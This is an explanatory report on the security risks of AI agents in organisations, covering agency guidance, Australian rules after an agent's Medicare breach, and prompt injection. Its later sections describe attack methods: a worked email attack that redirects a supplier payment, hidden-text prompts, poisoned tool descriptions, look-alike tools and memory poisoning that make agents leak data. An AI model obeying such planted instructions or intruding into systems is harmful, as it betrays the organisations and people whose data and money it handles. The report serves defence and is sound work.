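# Security risks of AI agents in organisations: how they rank and what security agencies advise

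## What is an AI agent, and why does it change an organisation's security?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools to reach a goal. A language model is a program that continues the text it is given, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as sending an email, querying a database or running code. Organisations are connecting agents to mailboxes, payment systems, source code and customer records. These connections create the security problem, because an agent can wrongly change a bank record before anyone checks, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it.

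Six national agencies define agentic AI systems in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with partners in Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US and published on 1 May 2026. They describe these systems as one or more agents that rely on an AI model to "reason about the state of the world, make decisions and take actions". According to the agencies, these systems differ from earlier language-model software because they act autonomously, plan over long stretches and pursue objectives that nobody has fully specified. Underspecified objectives matter for security because an organisation that sets one, such as the agencies' example "Minimise downtime for this server", has not decided which actions it is authorising.

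Large companies are the main adopters. In the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion reported scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22% (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Writing software is the most common use that researchers have measured. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 agent tools that developers had published by February 2026 and found that software development and related IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. Those figures probably overstate programming's share, because Stein drew on public code repositories and could not observe the tools that companies build for themselves.

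*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews and surveys of people who build agents, found deployed agents in 26 fields, most often technology, finance and corporate services. One agent in the study prepares insurance approvals for clinicians, another helps sales staff with customer care, and a third sorts software incidents for engineers. By September 2026, some early adopters were learning to make fewer, more targeted deployments, according to *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026). They included Adobe, Salesforce, the IT services firm Kyndryl and the mining company Freeport-McMoRan.

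### How an agent works

Every agent runs on a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same loop works for office tasks. Suppose a company uses an agent for accounts payable, which means checking and paying suppliers' bills. The agent reads suppliers' emails, checks their invoices against contracts, updates their bank details and prepares payments for a member of the finance team to release. On Monday, the finance manager gives it the goal of having this week's invoices ready for Friday's payment run.

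1. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles a text called the prompt. This holds the company's standing instructions, the manager's goal and a description of each tool, including the details that a call to the tool must supply.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. Here it returns a request to search the mailbox for unread messages.
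3. The harness runs the search. Up to this point the model has touched nothing outside itself; it has produced a few words naming a tool, and the harness turns those words into an action.
4. The harness adds the result, in this case the text of the emails, to the end of the prompt.
5. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, which picks the next action in the light of what the emails contain. One supplier has sent an invoice and mentioned a change of bank, so the model requests the contract, then the supplier's record, then an edit to that record.
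6. The loop stops when the model returns a message instead of a tool call, perhaps that eleven payments are ready and one invoice needs a query.

Bolin notes that a single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and that each new prompt begins with the entire previous prompt. An email that the agent read at the start of the job is therefore still in the text the model uses to choose its thirtieth action. The prompt can't outgrow the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. When a job in Codex approaches that limit, the software replaces the accumulated text with a shorter version and continues.

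The model chooses the agent's actions, and most organisations rent the model. In 17 of the 20 deployments that Pan and colleagues studied in depth, the team used a proprietary model. In their survey, 70% of the deployed systems ran on off-the-shelf models that the teams had not retrained. A company that deploys an agent must therefore usually secure a system whose central component it did not build and cannot inspect.

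An organisation has more control over the harness than over the model. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists planning, tool use, checking outputs and coordinating several agents among a harness's functions, and stresses that capability comes from this engineered system and not from the model alone. The harness can also enforce limits, because it can block a tool call the model has chosen to make, whereas an instruction in the prompt can only influence the model's choice.

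Such limits may cover only some of an agent's tools, even when the agent is said to "run in a sandbox". Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and networks the tool can reach. Bolin points out that this sandbox does not cover tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely used standard for connecting tools to agents. Those tools have to enforce their own limits.

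Tools determine what an agent can do. Stein sorts them into perception tools, which fetch and read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. General-purpose tools allow an agent to do more than specialised ones. For example, a tool that controls a web browser lets the agent act on anything the browser can reach, while a tool that drafts payments lets it do only that. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of tool use by Stein's measure, and general-purpose tools for operating a browser or a whole computer drove the increase. The measure is based on downloads, so it is better evidence of which tools people install than of what their agents do with them.

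An agent also has two less visible parts, memory and credentials. Memory is information that the harness stores and puts back into later prompts, such as a note that a certain supplier always bills in euros. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that an agent uses to prove to another system that it is allowed in. The finance system in the example checks the credential that comes with a request, but it cannot check whether the reasoning behind the request was sound.

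The company has configured its accounts-payable agent as follows.

| Task | What the agent reads | Tool | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read suppliers' emails | Messages and attached invoices | Mailbox search | Read the accounts-payable mailbox |
| Check contracts | Contracts and purchase orders | Document search | Read the contract repository |
| Update bank details | The supplier's current record | Supplier-record editor | Read and change supplier records |
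| Prepare payments | Invoices due and supplier records | Payment drafting | Create payments in the finance system, but not release them |

The set-up is similar to a hypothetical example in the agencies' joint guidance, in which an organisation lets an agent handle procurement approvals and vendor correspondence and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contract files.

### How agents differ from chatbots and from ordinary automation

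Suppose a model misreads an invoice for £4,800 as £48,000. If an employee is using the model through a chat window, they see the wrong figure and have a chance to notice it. An accounts-payable agent running on the same model would put the figure into a draft payment, and there would be a chance to notice the error only if the company had arranged for someone to check the draft.

Agents in live use have deleted working databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Stein notes that they could do so because they had tools for irreversible actions. An agent with only reasoning tools can mislead its user, but it cannot act on the error itself. The developer largely determines how often a model errs, but the organisation that deploys it decides which errors can turn into actions.

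Organisations can also now easily move from a chatbot to an agent without noticing. Anthropic and OpenAI both added a ready-made Google Calendar tool to their chat products during 2025. Staff at an organisation that approved a chatbot two years ago may now have an agent because someone switched on such a connection.

Companies automated payments long before language models existed, and that older software also acts without asking. It follows steps a programmer wrote in advance, such as comparing the invoice number and amount with the purchase order and queuing the payment if they match. A tester can list the branches and try each one. An agent's model instead generates the steps while the job is running. The agencies warn in the joint guidance that even identical prompts can lead to different actions, partly because model output involves chance and partly because the surrounding data changes.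 Testing an agent is therefore closer to sampling its behaviour than to checking every path. Everything in an email can also affect what an agent does next, whereas a conventional program extracts the amount and account number and ignores the rest.

Many organisations keep their agents much closer to conventional automation than the definitions suggest. Pan and colleagues found that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and that teams give up capability to keep control. Their data come from April to November 2025 and disproportionately from the researchers' own professional networks, so the figure is more representative of careful early deployments than of the whole field a year later.

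More recent evidence suggests that agents often act without supervision, at least in software. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey by the trade publication VentureBeat of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56% of respondents said that they already let some changes to live systems go through with automated checks but no human review, or were preparing to do so within a year. The July figure was 75%, and the difference is probably partly due to who responded each month.

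### The security terms

A privilege is permission to do something specific on a computer system, such as reading a mailbox or editing a supplier's record. Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. The rule is much older than AI agents. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, quotes the computer scientist Jerome Saltzer's version, which says that every program should run with "the least amount of privilege necessary to complete the job". In the joint guidance, the agencies give the example of a calendar assistant that breaks the rule because it can read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

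Untrusted input is content that someone outside the organisation's control could have written or altered, including what tools return. An email from a long-standing, honest supplier is still untrusted input, because someone else may have got into the supplier's mailbox.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it to the agent, and indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. It works because the model receives instructions and data as one continuous text, and according to *Agentic AI and Security*, nobody has a rigorous way to separate them. The agencies' joint guidance gives the example of a phishing email whose text induces an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

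A confused deputy is a trusted program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. In one scenario from the joint guidance that fits this pattern, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs without anyone stealing a password or breaking in, because its own permissions allow the deletion and nothing in the system compares them with the employee's.

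A component's blast radius is everything that could be harmed if that component failed or was taken over. For the accounts-payable agent, the permissions column of the table gives a first estimate: the mailbox, the contract repository, the supplier records and the draft payments. This estimate is a minimum, because the radius also includes any person or system that relies on those records without checking them.

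## What have security agencies advised, and is any of it binding?

The main advice from national security agencies is never to give an AI agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This advice comes from the joint guidance of 1 May 2026, which has no legal force. Australia imposes binding security rules on its own government bodies, but the order it issued after an AI agent broke into a Medicare website covers old computer systems, not the agents that departments deploy.

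### What the joint guidance contains

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote the guidance with five partners: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency in the US, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the UK. It is meant for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. The agencies say they wrote it because agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where a failure could threaten national security.

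The rule on access applies "especially to sensitive data or critical systems". The rule on tasks is stricter, because it excludes some uses however well an organisation controls access. On a plain reading, it excludes the accounts-payable agent described earlier, because suppliers' bank details are sensitive and one wrong change could send a payment to a thief.

The agencies also want organisations to ask whether a repetitive task needs an agent. They suggest considering other solutions, including scaling back or dropping processes that have little value. If most of a company's suppliers send invoices in a standard format, for example, conventional software could match those invoices to purchase orders without a language model.

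The guidance sorts the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when an attacker steals or imitates its identity.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure set-up choices, such as checking an agent's permissions only when it starts.
- Behaviour risks arise when an agent acts in ways its designers did not intend, with or without an attacker's involvement.
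- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside components, which can spread a single fault.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can establish what caused an action or who is responsible for it.

These categories overlap. The guidance illustrates privilege risks with a procurement scenario in which an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to an agent and uses the agent's excessive access to approve payments. The compromised tool is also a structural problem, and the incident is an accountability problem because the payments go through under the agent's trusted identity and look normal in the logs. An organisation that gave each category to a different team could easily miss that one incident involves several of them.

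The agencies group their recommended practices by the four stages of a system's life. The table shows how many practices they list for each stage, with one example.

| Stage | Main readers | Practices | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | 14 | Keep a register of approved agents and deny access to any agent not on it |
| Develop | Developers and vendors | 34 | Restrict the agent to approved tools and versions |
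| Deploy | Vendors and operators | 23 | Begin with limited access and autonomy, then extend them in phases |
| Operate | Vendors and operators | 37 | Hold any request to delete logs until a person has approved it |

An operator is an organisation that runs an agent, whoever built it. Most organisations rent their models, so the 60 practices for deployment and operation are the ones that mainly concern them. The agencies suggest that operators use the other two lists when choosing a product. The company in the accounts-payable example cannot redesign its vendor's software, but before signing a contract it can ask whether each agent has its own identity and whether the product records every tool call.

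The agencies recommend evaluating an agent continuously while it runs and using the results to decide whether to widen or reduce its access. The accounts-payable company might first let its agent read invoices and suggest payments, and allow it to draft payments only after staff had compared its suggestions with their own work for some weeks. Until standards and testing methods mature, the agencies say, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should prioritise being able to contain and reverse mistakes over gains in efficiency.

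### Why the agencies treat agent security as ordinary cyber security

The agencies advise organisations to manage agents within their existing cyber security frameworks instead of creating a separate discipline for AI. They argue that an AI system is fundamentally an IT system. It runs on software and hardware, operates over networks and exchanges data with other services, so it faces many of the same threats as other IT systems. For example, the attacker in the procurement scenario exploits a compromised software component and an account with too much access, two problems that security teams faced long before anyone deployed an agent.

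Under this advice, the team that reviews employees' access to the finance system would also review the agent's access, and the team that responds to a stolen password would also respond to a hijacked agent. The agencies consider this integration especially important for agents because autonomy and complexity can make conventional weaknesses more damaging. For example, an agent pursuing its goal may try every permission it has, including excessive permissions that an employee might never use.

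An appendix to the joint guidance sets out what an organisation should have in place before it introduces agents, and most of the list would apply to any software. It includes:

- strong authentication;
- least-privilege access;
- credentials that expire when the job is complete;
- checks on third-party software;
- a response plan for security incidents that staff test regularly.

A company whose finance staff share one administrator password is therefore not ready to give an agent an account, however safe the agent's model is.

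Ordinary cyber security is not enough, so the agencies also recommend strengthening AI-specific practices. They acknowledge that rules designed for human staff do not always work for agents, that security tools for agents have gaps and that the relevant standards are immature. Lists of known attacks are also incomplete. The agencies name two: the 2025 top ten for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, and ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US research organisation MITRE. Both focus on the weaknesses of language models, so they may miss attacks that are possible only against agents. The guidance's further reading includes a newer OWASP list specific to agents.

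Australia's Department of Home Affairs also prioritised basic security measures in a 2026 policy advisory for government bodies. The advisory concerns frontier AI, the most capable models, which can help attackers exploit old and badly maintained systems faster. GovTech Review's *Getting the basics right* reports that the department expects a "vulnerability storm" and believes the government's most effective defence is to apply security fundamentals consistently. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that agencies do not need the most advanced models to defend themselves.

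A later Australian review, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), examined the Medicare breach and the government's response to it. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* agrees that the fundamentals remain essential, but recommends greater use of AI to strengthen cyber defence. The two positions are compatible, since an agency can use AI to find weaknesses in its systems without access to the most powerful model available.

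### How the advice developed

Agencies have been responding both to organisations' adoption of agents and to AI's growing ability to break into computer systems, so documents with similar titles can address different problems. Some explain how to control an organisation's own agents, some how to use AI for cyber defence, and some how to protect systems from other people's agents.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in a December 2025 post that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection. The joint guidance followed in May and covered the whole range of risks of adopting agents.

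CISA (2026) announced the guidance in the US on the day of publication, explaining that organisations were increasingly integrating agents into "mission-critical environments". The announcement's summary of the recommendations includes the rule against broad access but omits the stricter rule that agents should do only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

On 27 May, ASD issued guidance on defenders' use of AI in six cyber security functions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Signals Directorate issued guidance on integrating artificial intelligence into cyber security operations* (2026). On 4 June, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which oversees government technology, added a section on agents to its technical standard for AI. According to the DTA (2026), the section is meant to help government agencies give AI systems more autonomy while keeping human oversight and control.

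Canada published its own web edition of the joint guidance on 21 July and modified it on 10 September. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) keeps both main rules and changes little else. It recommends adopting agents "cautiously", where the Australian edition says "with security in mind". It also defines agents as relying on a large language model, while the Australian edition allows for other kinds of AI model. An organisation working in both countries can treat the two editions as the same advice.

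On 24 July, ASD issued further guidance on cyber defence, this time on how to adopt agents securely for that purpose. Digital Policy Alert's *Signals Directorate published guidance on secure adoption of agentic artificial intelligence systems* (2026) records that this followed testing by OpenAI. ASD has also issued guidance on harnesses. On 20 August, the NCSC issued interim advice that distinguishes levels of agent autonomy, ahead of the formal guidance it had promised.

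The Australian government then moved from advice to orders because an OpenAI agent had broken into a website holding statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The breach happened on 18 June. The prime minister told the public on 24 September, and the government announced an order to its departments six days later.

### Which rules are binding

The joint guidance is not binding. Its disclaimer describes the material as general, warns readers not to treat it as legal advice and rejects liability for any loss from relying on it. CISA urges organisations to "read and implement" the guidance, but its announcement sets no deadline or penalty.

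Australian government bodies have binding security obligations under the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF). The head of the Department of Home Affairs can issue directions under the framework after considering advice from the government's technical authorities. The person or board responsible for each government body must comply with these directions, according to the department's *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*.

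One such direction already concerns AI. Since February 2025, government bodies have had to remove all products of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek from their systems and prevent staff from using them. The direction does not limit what other suppliers' agents may do. A broader direction from October 2025 requires government bodies to follow a technology standard with mandatory requirements for products, applications and web services. These requirements could cover an agent that a body buys as a product.

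The order that followed the Medicare breach has three reported requirements:

- Departments must complete a stocktake of their legacy systems within six months, according to iTnews' *Home Affairs orders gov-wide 'legacy' system stocktake within six months*. Legacy systems are old hardware or software that an organisation can no longer properly update or secure.
- They must urgently review the cyber security of outdated systems, as reported in CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).
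- They must speed up the replacement of old systems, beginning with the more important ones, according to The Queenslander's *AI breach prompts leaders to hit refresh on old tech* (2026).

The Queenslander calls the order a directive from the Home Affairs department but does not identify the legal instrument behind it, so it is unclear whether the order is a formal PSPF direction, which would carry a duty to comply.

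Richard Marles, the acting home affairs minister, said the order's changes were meant to counter both deliberate AI attacks and accidental ones like OpenAI's. The changes protect government systems from agents that other people run, so a department could meet all three requirements and still give its own agent access to all its staff's mailboxes.

The DTA sets the rules for the Australian government's own use of AI. Its policy on responsible use applies to non-corporate Commonwealth entities, the departments and agencies that are legally part of the government. The DTA (2026) exempts the defence portfolio and the national intelligence community, and only encourages government-owned corporations to follow the policy.

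The DTA's new section on agents is mostly advice. The DTA says the section "sets clear expectations", but Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* describes it as best-practice guidance and notes that the technical standard's existing requirements still apply. A government agency's firmest obligations therefore come from general rules on AI.

AI developers may face further obligations. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in August but did not notify the government until 10 September, when it wrote to a department's public inbox. ASD heard about it five days later. PM&C judged both the timing and the method inadequate. Reporting is not yet mandatory, but PM&C recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents that agents cause.

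These Australian government rules do not apply to ordinary private companies, but general law still covers what their agents do. For example, Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations that process personal data to use security measures appropriate to the risk, whether a person or an agent handles the data. The joint guidance also refers readers to two voluntary documents, the UK government's code of practice for the cyber security of AI and the AI risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST.

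Voluntary guidance can still have practical consequences. A customer can require compliance in a contract, and an insurer can ask about it before offering cover. After an incident, a regulator or court might use the guidance to judge whether a company took reasonable care. The agencies recommend that organisations decide in advance who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk. A company that has done so can at least show that someone was responsible for considering the advice.

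### How useful is the guidance?

Organisations can ignore voluntary guidance, and some apparently do. The agencies want a person to approve any high-impact action before an agent takes it. Three months after they published that advice, more than half of the respondents to the VentureBeat survey described earlier were skipping human review for some changes or preparing to. This suggests that many organisations are moving towards less supervision, but it does not show how many disregard the guidance, because some of those changes may have been minor.

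Making the guidance compulsory would not guarantee better security. In July 2024, a Department of Home Affairs direction required Australian government bodies to identify their vulnerable technology and manage the risks. The following year, 59% of government bodies told ASD that legacy technology was affecting their ability to implement key security controls, according to Information Age's *AI agents are raising the stakes for Australia's legacy IT* (2026). By September 2026, the government was ordering another stocktake. Replacing old systems requires money and someone responsible for the work, which a direction does not provide. A requirement may still help, but Australia's experience suggests that progress is slow without funding.

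Length is a more practical problem. The four stages contain 108 recommended practices, not counting the appendix and a chapter on future threats. An organisation that rents its model can't carry out some of them, such as training the agent in simulated environments. The agencies do label each stage with who it is mainly for, so a company that buys an agent can start with the 60 practices for deployment and operation. Even 60 would be a lot for a small business with one IT manager.

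The advice is also generic, though some parts are much more specific. An organisation cannot tell when it has done enough to "implement robust input validation and sanitisation". But an auditor could quickly check whether an agent can alter its own logs, which the agencies say it should not be able to do. Some generality is unavoidable in a document for defence departments, utilities and private companies in five countries, and detailed instructions for particular products would quickly go out of date. An organisation can remove much of the vagueness by turning each practice it adopts into a test that its system can pass or fail.

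The lack of priorities is harder to excuse. The agencies arrange their practices by stage rather than importance, so a company that can adopt only ten of them can't tell from the guidance which ten to choose. The guidance does give a rough order of work, in which an organisation first asks whether it needs an agent, then puts the basic security measures in the appendix in place, and then starts with a low-risk task and little access. The agencies also single out strict adherence to least privilege as critical.

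Beyond that, the agencies had little evidence for a ranking. They say threat intelligence about agents is still evolving, and they warn that existing security tests only partly reflect real deployments and can give different results after small changes in wording.

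## How can outsiders steer an agent through what it reads?

An outsider can steer an AI agent by putting instructions into something the agent will read, such as an email, a web page, a tool's description or a note in its memory. This is called indirect prompt injection, and no known defence stops it completely. In a large public contest with results published in 2026, most attempts failed, but attackers succeeded against every model tested. The British and Australian security agencies therefore advise organisations to expect some attacks to work, and to use ordinary software to limit what a manipulated agent can do.

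### How one email can redirect a payment

Suppose a thief wants the money that the company in the accounts-payable example owes to one of its suppliers.

1. The thief writes an email that appears to come from the supplier, or breaks into the supplier's mailbox and sends it from there. The email contains an ordinary message about an invoice. It also contains an instruction to replace the supplier's bank details with the thief's, perhaps in white text that a person would not notice.
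2. The agent searches the mailbox for unread messages, and the harness adds the email to the prompt.
3. The model chooses the next action. If it treats the thief's sentence as an instruction, it requests an edit to the supplier's record.
4. The harness checks whether the agent may edit supplier records. It may, so the finance system accepts the new account number.
5. The agent prepares a payment for a genuine invoice. The draft shows the right supplier and the right amount, but the thief's account number.
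6. On Friday, a member of the finance team releases the payment.

The thief needs no password for any of the company's systems. The model makes a mistake only at step 3, and the company could still stop the theft at step 4 or step 6. The company already requires a person to release each payment, but that person will probably miss the fraud unless the screen shows that the account number changed this week.

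Criminals tricked finance staff in a similar way long before agents existed, by writing to say that a supplier had changed banks. The same lie can fool an agent without any hidden instruction. Prompt injection also lets criminals give the agent orders. For example, the email could tell it to skip its usual comparison with the contract, or to leave the change out of its report to the manager.

The company can't solve the problem by blocking every email that asks to change a supplier's bank details, because suppliers do change banks and updating their records is part of the agent's job. The agent has to act on some of these requests and refuse others that look almost the same.

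### Attacks on workplace products

Researchers have shown that such attacks work on products many companies use. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. An attacker only had to send the employee one email, which the employee did not need to open. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow its instructions and send internal data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

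Two months later, the security researcher Michael Bargury demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT through a shared Google Drive document. Schneier (2025), in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, describes a file that looked like a company policy on meetings but held a 300-word prompt in white, size-one text. The victim asked ChatGPT to summarise a recent meeting, but the hidden prompt contained instructions to search the victim's Drive for secret access keys instead.

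Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) describes a similar weakness, in which content in a shared document could silently send data out when an employee ran a normal search. The victims in all these cases were using the products as intended, so training staff to avoid suspicious links would not have protected them.

These were researchers' demonstrations, and evidence about real attacks is more limited. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point's detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Some of the rise may reflect better detection, and the figures do not show how many attacks succeeded.

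### Tools, components and memory

Attackers can use channels other than email, because anything that a tool returns goes into the prompt, including web pages that strangers wrote and contracts that suppliers drafted. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn in the joint guidance that a two-way connection can let a tool send arbitrary instructions back to the model.

Outsiders can also steer an agent through a tool's description. The harness normally puts tool descriptions into the prompt before the job begins, so a malicious description can influence an agent that never calls the tool. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this by connecting an assistant to a genuine WhatsApp tool and a second tool that supposedly supplied a random fact of the day. The second tool later changed its description to include instructions for using WhatsApp, and the assistant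 sent the user's message history to an attacker's number. SmarterArticles points out that asking the user to approve new tools gave little protection, because the assistant sent the messages through a tool the user had already approved.

A tool's description can also mislead an agent without containing any instruction. According to the joint guidance, agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so an attacker can get agents to choose a malicious tool by describing it persuasively.

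Attackers can also publish tools whose names match or resemble those of legitimate ones, which the agencies call "squatting". In September 2025, Koi Security reported on a tool that imitated one from the email service Postmark. The imitation worked normally for fifteen versions, but the next version secretly sent its author a copy of every email that passed through it. Even perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented the leak, because the tool copied the emails without needing to deceive the model.

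A legitimate component can become dangerous if an attacker takes it over. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation adds a third-party scheduling component to a customer-support agent without properly reviewing the component's privileges. An attacker then compromises the component and gains access to functions for managing customers' accounts. The agencies say such compromises can be very difficult to detect. They also warn that some tools load new software packages while running, so the code a company reviewed may differ from the code its agent uses.

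An agent's memory can make an attack last beyond the job in which it began. In September 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a malicious web page or document could plant an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory, and that this instruction made ChatGPT's Mac app send later conversations to an attacker. Attackers have since planted configuration files that agents load and trust session after session, according to SmarterArticles. Deleting the original email or web page does not remove an instruction the agent has already stored.

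The table applies each route to the accounts-payable agent and gives a control that the joint guidance recommends.

| Route | What could happen | Recommended control |
|---|---|---|
| Tool results | A contract contains an instruction to approve all of a supplier's invoices | Check what tools return for malicious or unsafe instructions |
| Tool descriptions | A currency converter's description tells the agent to send it suppliers' bank details | Write descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language |
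| Look-alike tools | IT staff install an imitation of the company's invoice reader | Allow only approved tools and versions, and check them regularly |
| Third-party components | An attacker alters the software that extracts amounts from invoices | Keep a register of trusted components and verify their sources |
| Memory | A planted note marks a fraudulent account as already verified | Monitor how the agent uses its memory |

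A company can fully enforce the controls on look-alike tools and third-party components, because software can compare a tool's identity and version with a list. Checking a tool's results for malicious instructions is much harder, because software must judge what the text means.

### Why prompt injection may never be fixed

In December 2025, the UK's NCSC explained the difficulty by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. David C, its technical director for platforms research, made the comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

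SQL is a language that programs use to send commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types SQL into a field meant for data, such as a box for searching by supplier name. Badly written software pastes the attacker's text into its own command, and the database runs both. The attacker may then be able to read or change the entire database.

Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries. The software sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the supplier's name separately. The database treats whatever fills the blank as data, even if it looks like a command. This works because a database processes commands and data differently, so developers can enforce the boundary between them.

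A language model has no such boundary. It receives one sequence of tokens (words and word fragments) and predicts the next one. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. If a CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate for interview, nothing in the model's construction makes it treat that text as data and the recruiter's text as an instruction.

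As early as 2022, the developer Simon Willison wrote about prompt injection and argued that models needed separate inputs for instructions and data, each treated independently. He suspected that this would be very hard, because AI companies would already have done it if it were easy.

Developers have since found partial substitutes. They label parts of the prompt as coming from the user or from a tool, train models to give instructions priority over anything in the data, and run filters that look for attacks. David C accepts that such methods can make attacks harder, but describes them as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't inherently make one. A model trained to ignore instructions in emails will usually do so, but training doesn't guarantee it in the way that parameterised queries prevent a database from treating data as commands.

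David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy. He argues that they can't fully fix a language model, so organisations should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks and treat the rest as residual risk. If a system can't tolerate that risk, it may be a poor use of a language model.

He writes only that there is a "good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection as they did SQL injection, which leaves room for a new kind of model that does separate instructions from data. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel of OWASP was still calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

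A mathematical argument also suggests that adding more filters will not be enough. According to Digital Watch's *New NIST study reveals inherent weaknesses in AI defences*, Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US standards institute NIST, used logic related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that no finite set of safety rules can withstand every possible adversarial prompt. The argument is about whether a successful prompt exists. For a company deciding whether to use an agent, it matters more how long an attacker would need to find one, which the argument does not establish.

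David C fears a wave of prompt injection attacks, similar to the earlier wave of SQL injection, if organisations build language models into most of their applications without designing for the risk. By his account, SQL injection attacks date from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites whose owners had not protected them. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Prompt injection may have no equivalent of the parameterised query as a fix.

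### Australia's advice to put controls in the harness

ASD took a firmer line in September 2026, saying that prompt injection cannot be fixed and urging organisations to use controls in the harness, as reported in iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*. ASD's guidance covers how the harness affects an agent's security, governance and operational risk.

The United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the harness as the layer through which a model affects things outside itself. An injected instruction can therefore change what the model proposes without changing what the harness permits.

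The company could give the accounts-payable agent a standing instruction that says "never change bank details without checking with the supplier", but the thief's email would also influence the model, which might follow the email instead. Alternatively, the company could program the harness to hold every change of bank details until an employee has phoned the supplier on the number in the contract. The email can't override this rule, because the harness does not interpret the email.

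The training organisation SANS and Amazon's cloud business AWS also regard instructions in a prompt as suggestions and recommend default-deny as the actual control, according to *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026). Under default-deny, the system refuses every action that a rule does not expressly allow. If a company forgets to write a rule, the agent can't finish a job, which staff will notice, rather than having a power that nobody meant to give it.

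AI developers broadly accept this division of work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading AI companies, says in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that developers still have work to do on prompt injection and memory poisoning. It points organisations that deploy agents towards established controls that do not depend on a model's judgement, such as sandboxes and least privilege. This suits developers because it moves part of the burden to their customers, but it matches the security agencies' advice.

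Harness controls also have limits. A harness can detect an agent's attempt to change a supplier's account number, but it can't determine whether the supplier has really changed banks. It must therefore block the change, refer it to a person or check a source that the attacker doesn't control. Each option reduces the time the agent was meant to save.

### How often do attacks succeed?

Published success rates range from zero to more than 90%. They depend on the model, the task, the defences and, above all, how hard the attacker tries.

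Attack success rates are highest when attackers study a defence before trying to break it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. In their original evaluations, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and other methods, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. They also ran a contest with over 500 participants, who defeated all the defences.

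The original tests had mostly used fixed collections of known attacks, so they didn't measure whether a defence could stop new ones. A company should therefore give little weight to a vendor's claim that its filter blocks 99% of attacks unless the testers were free to adapt. But these researchers could try many variations and see the results. A thief who emails a company usually gets much less feedback, so the 90% figure probably overstates the danger from an ordinary criminal.

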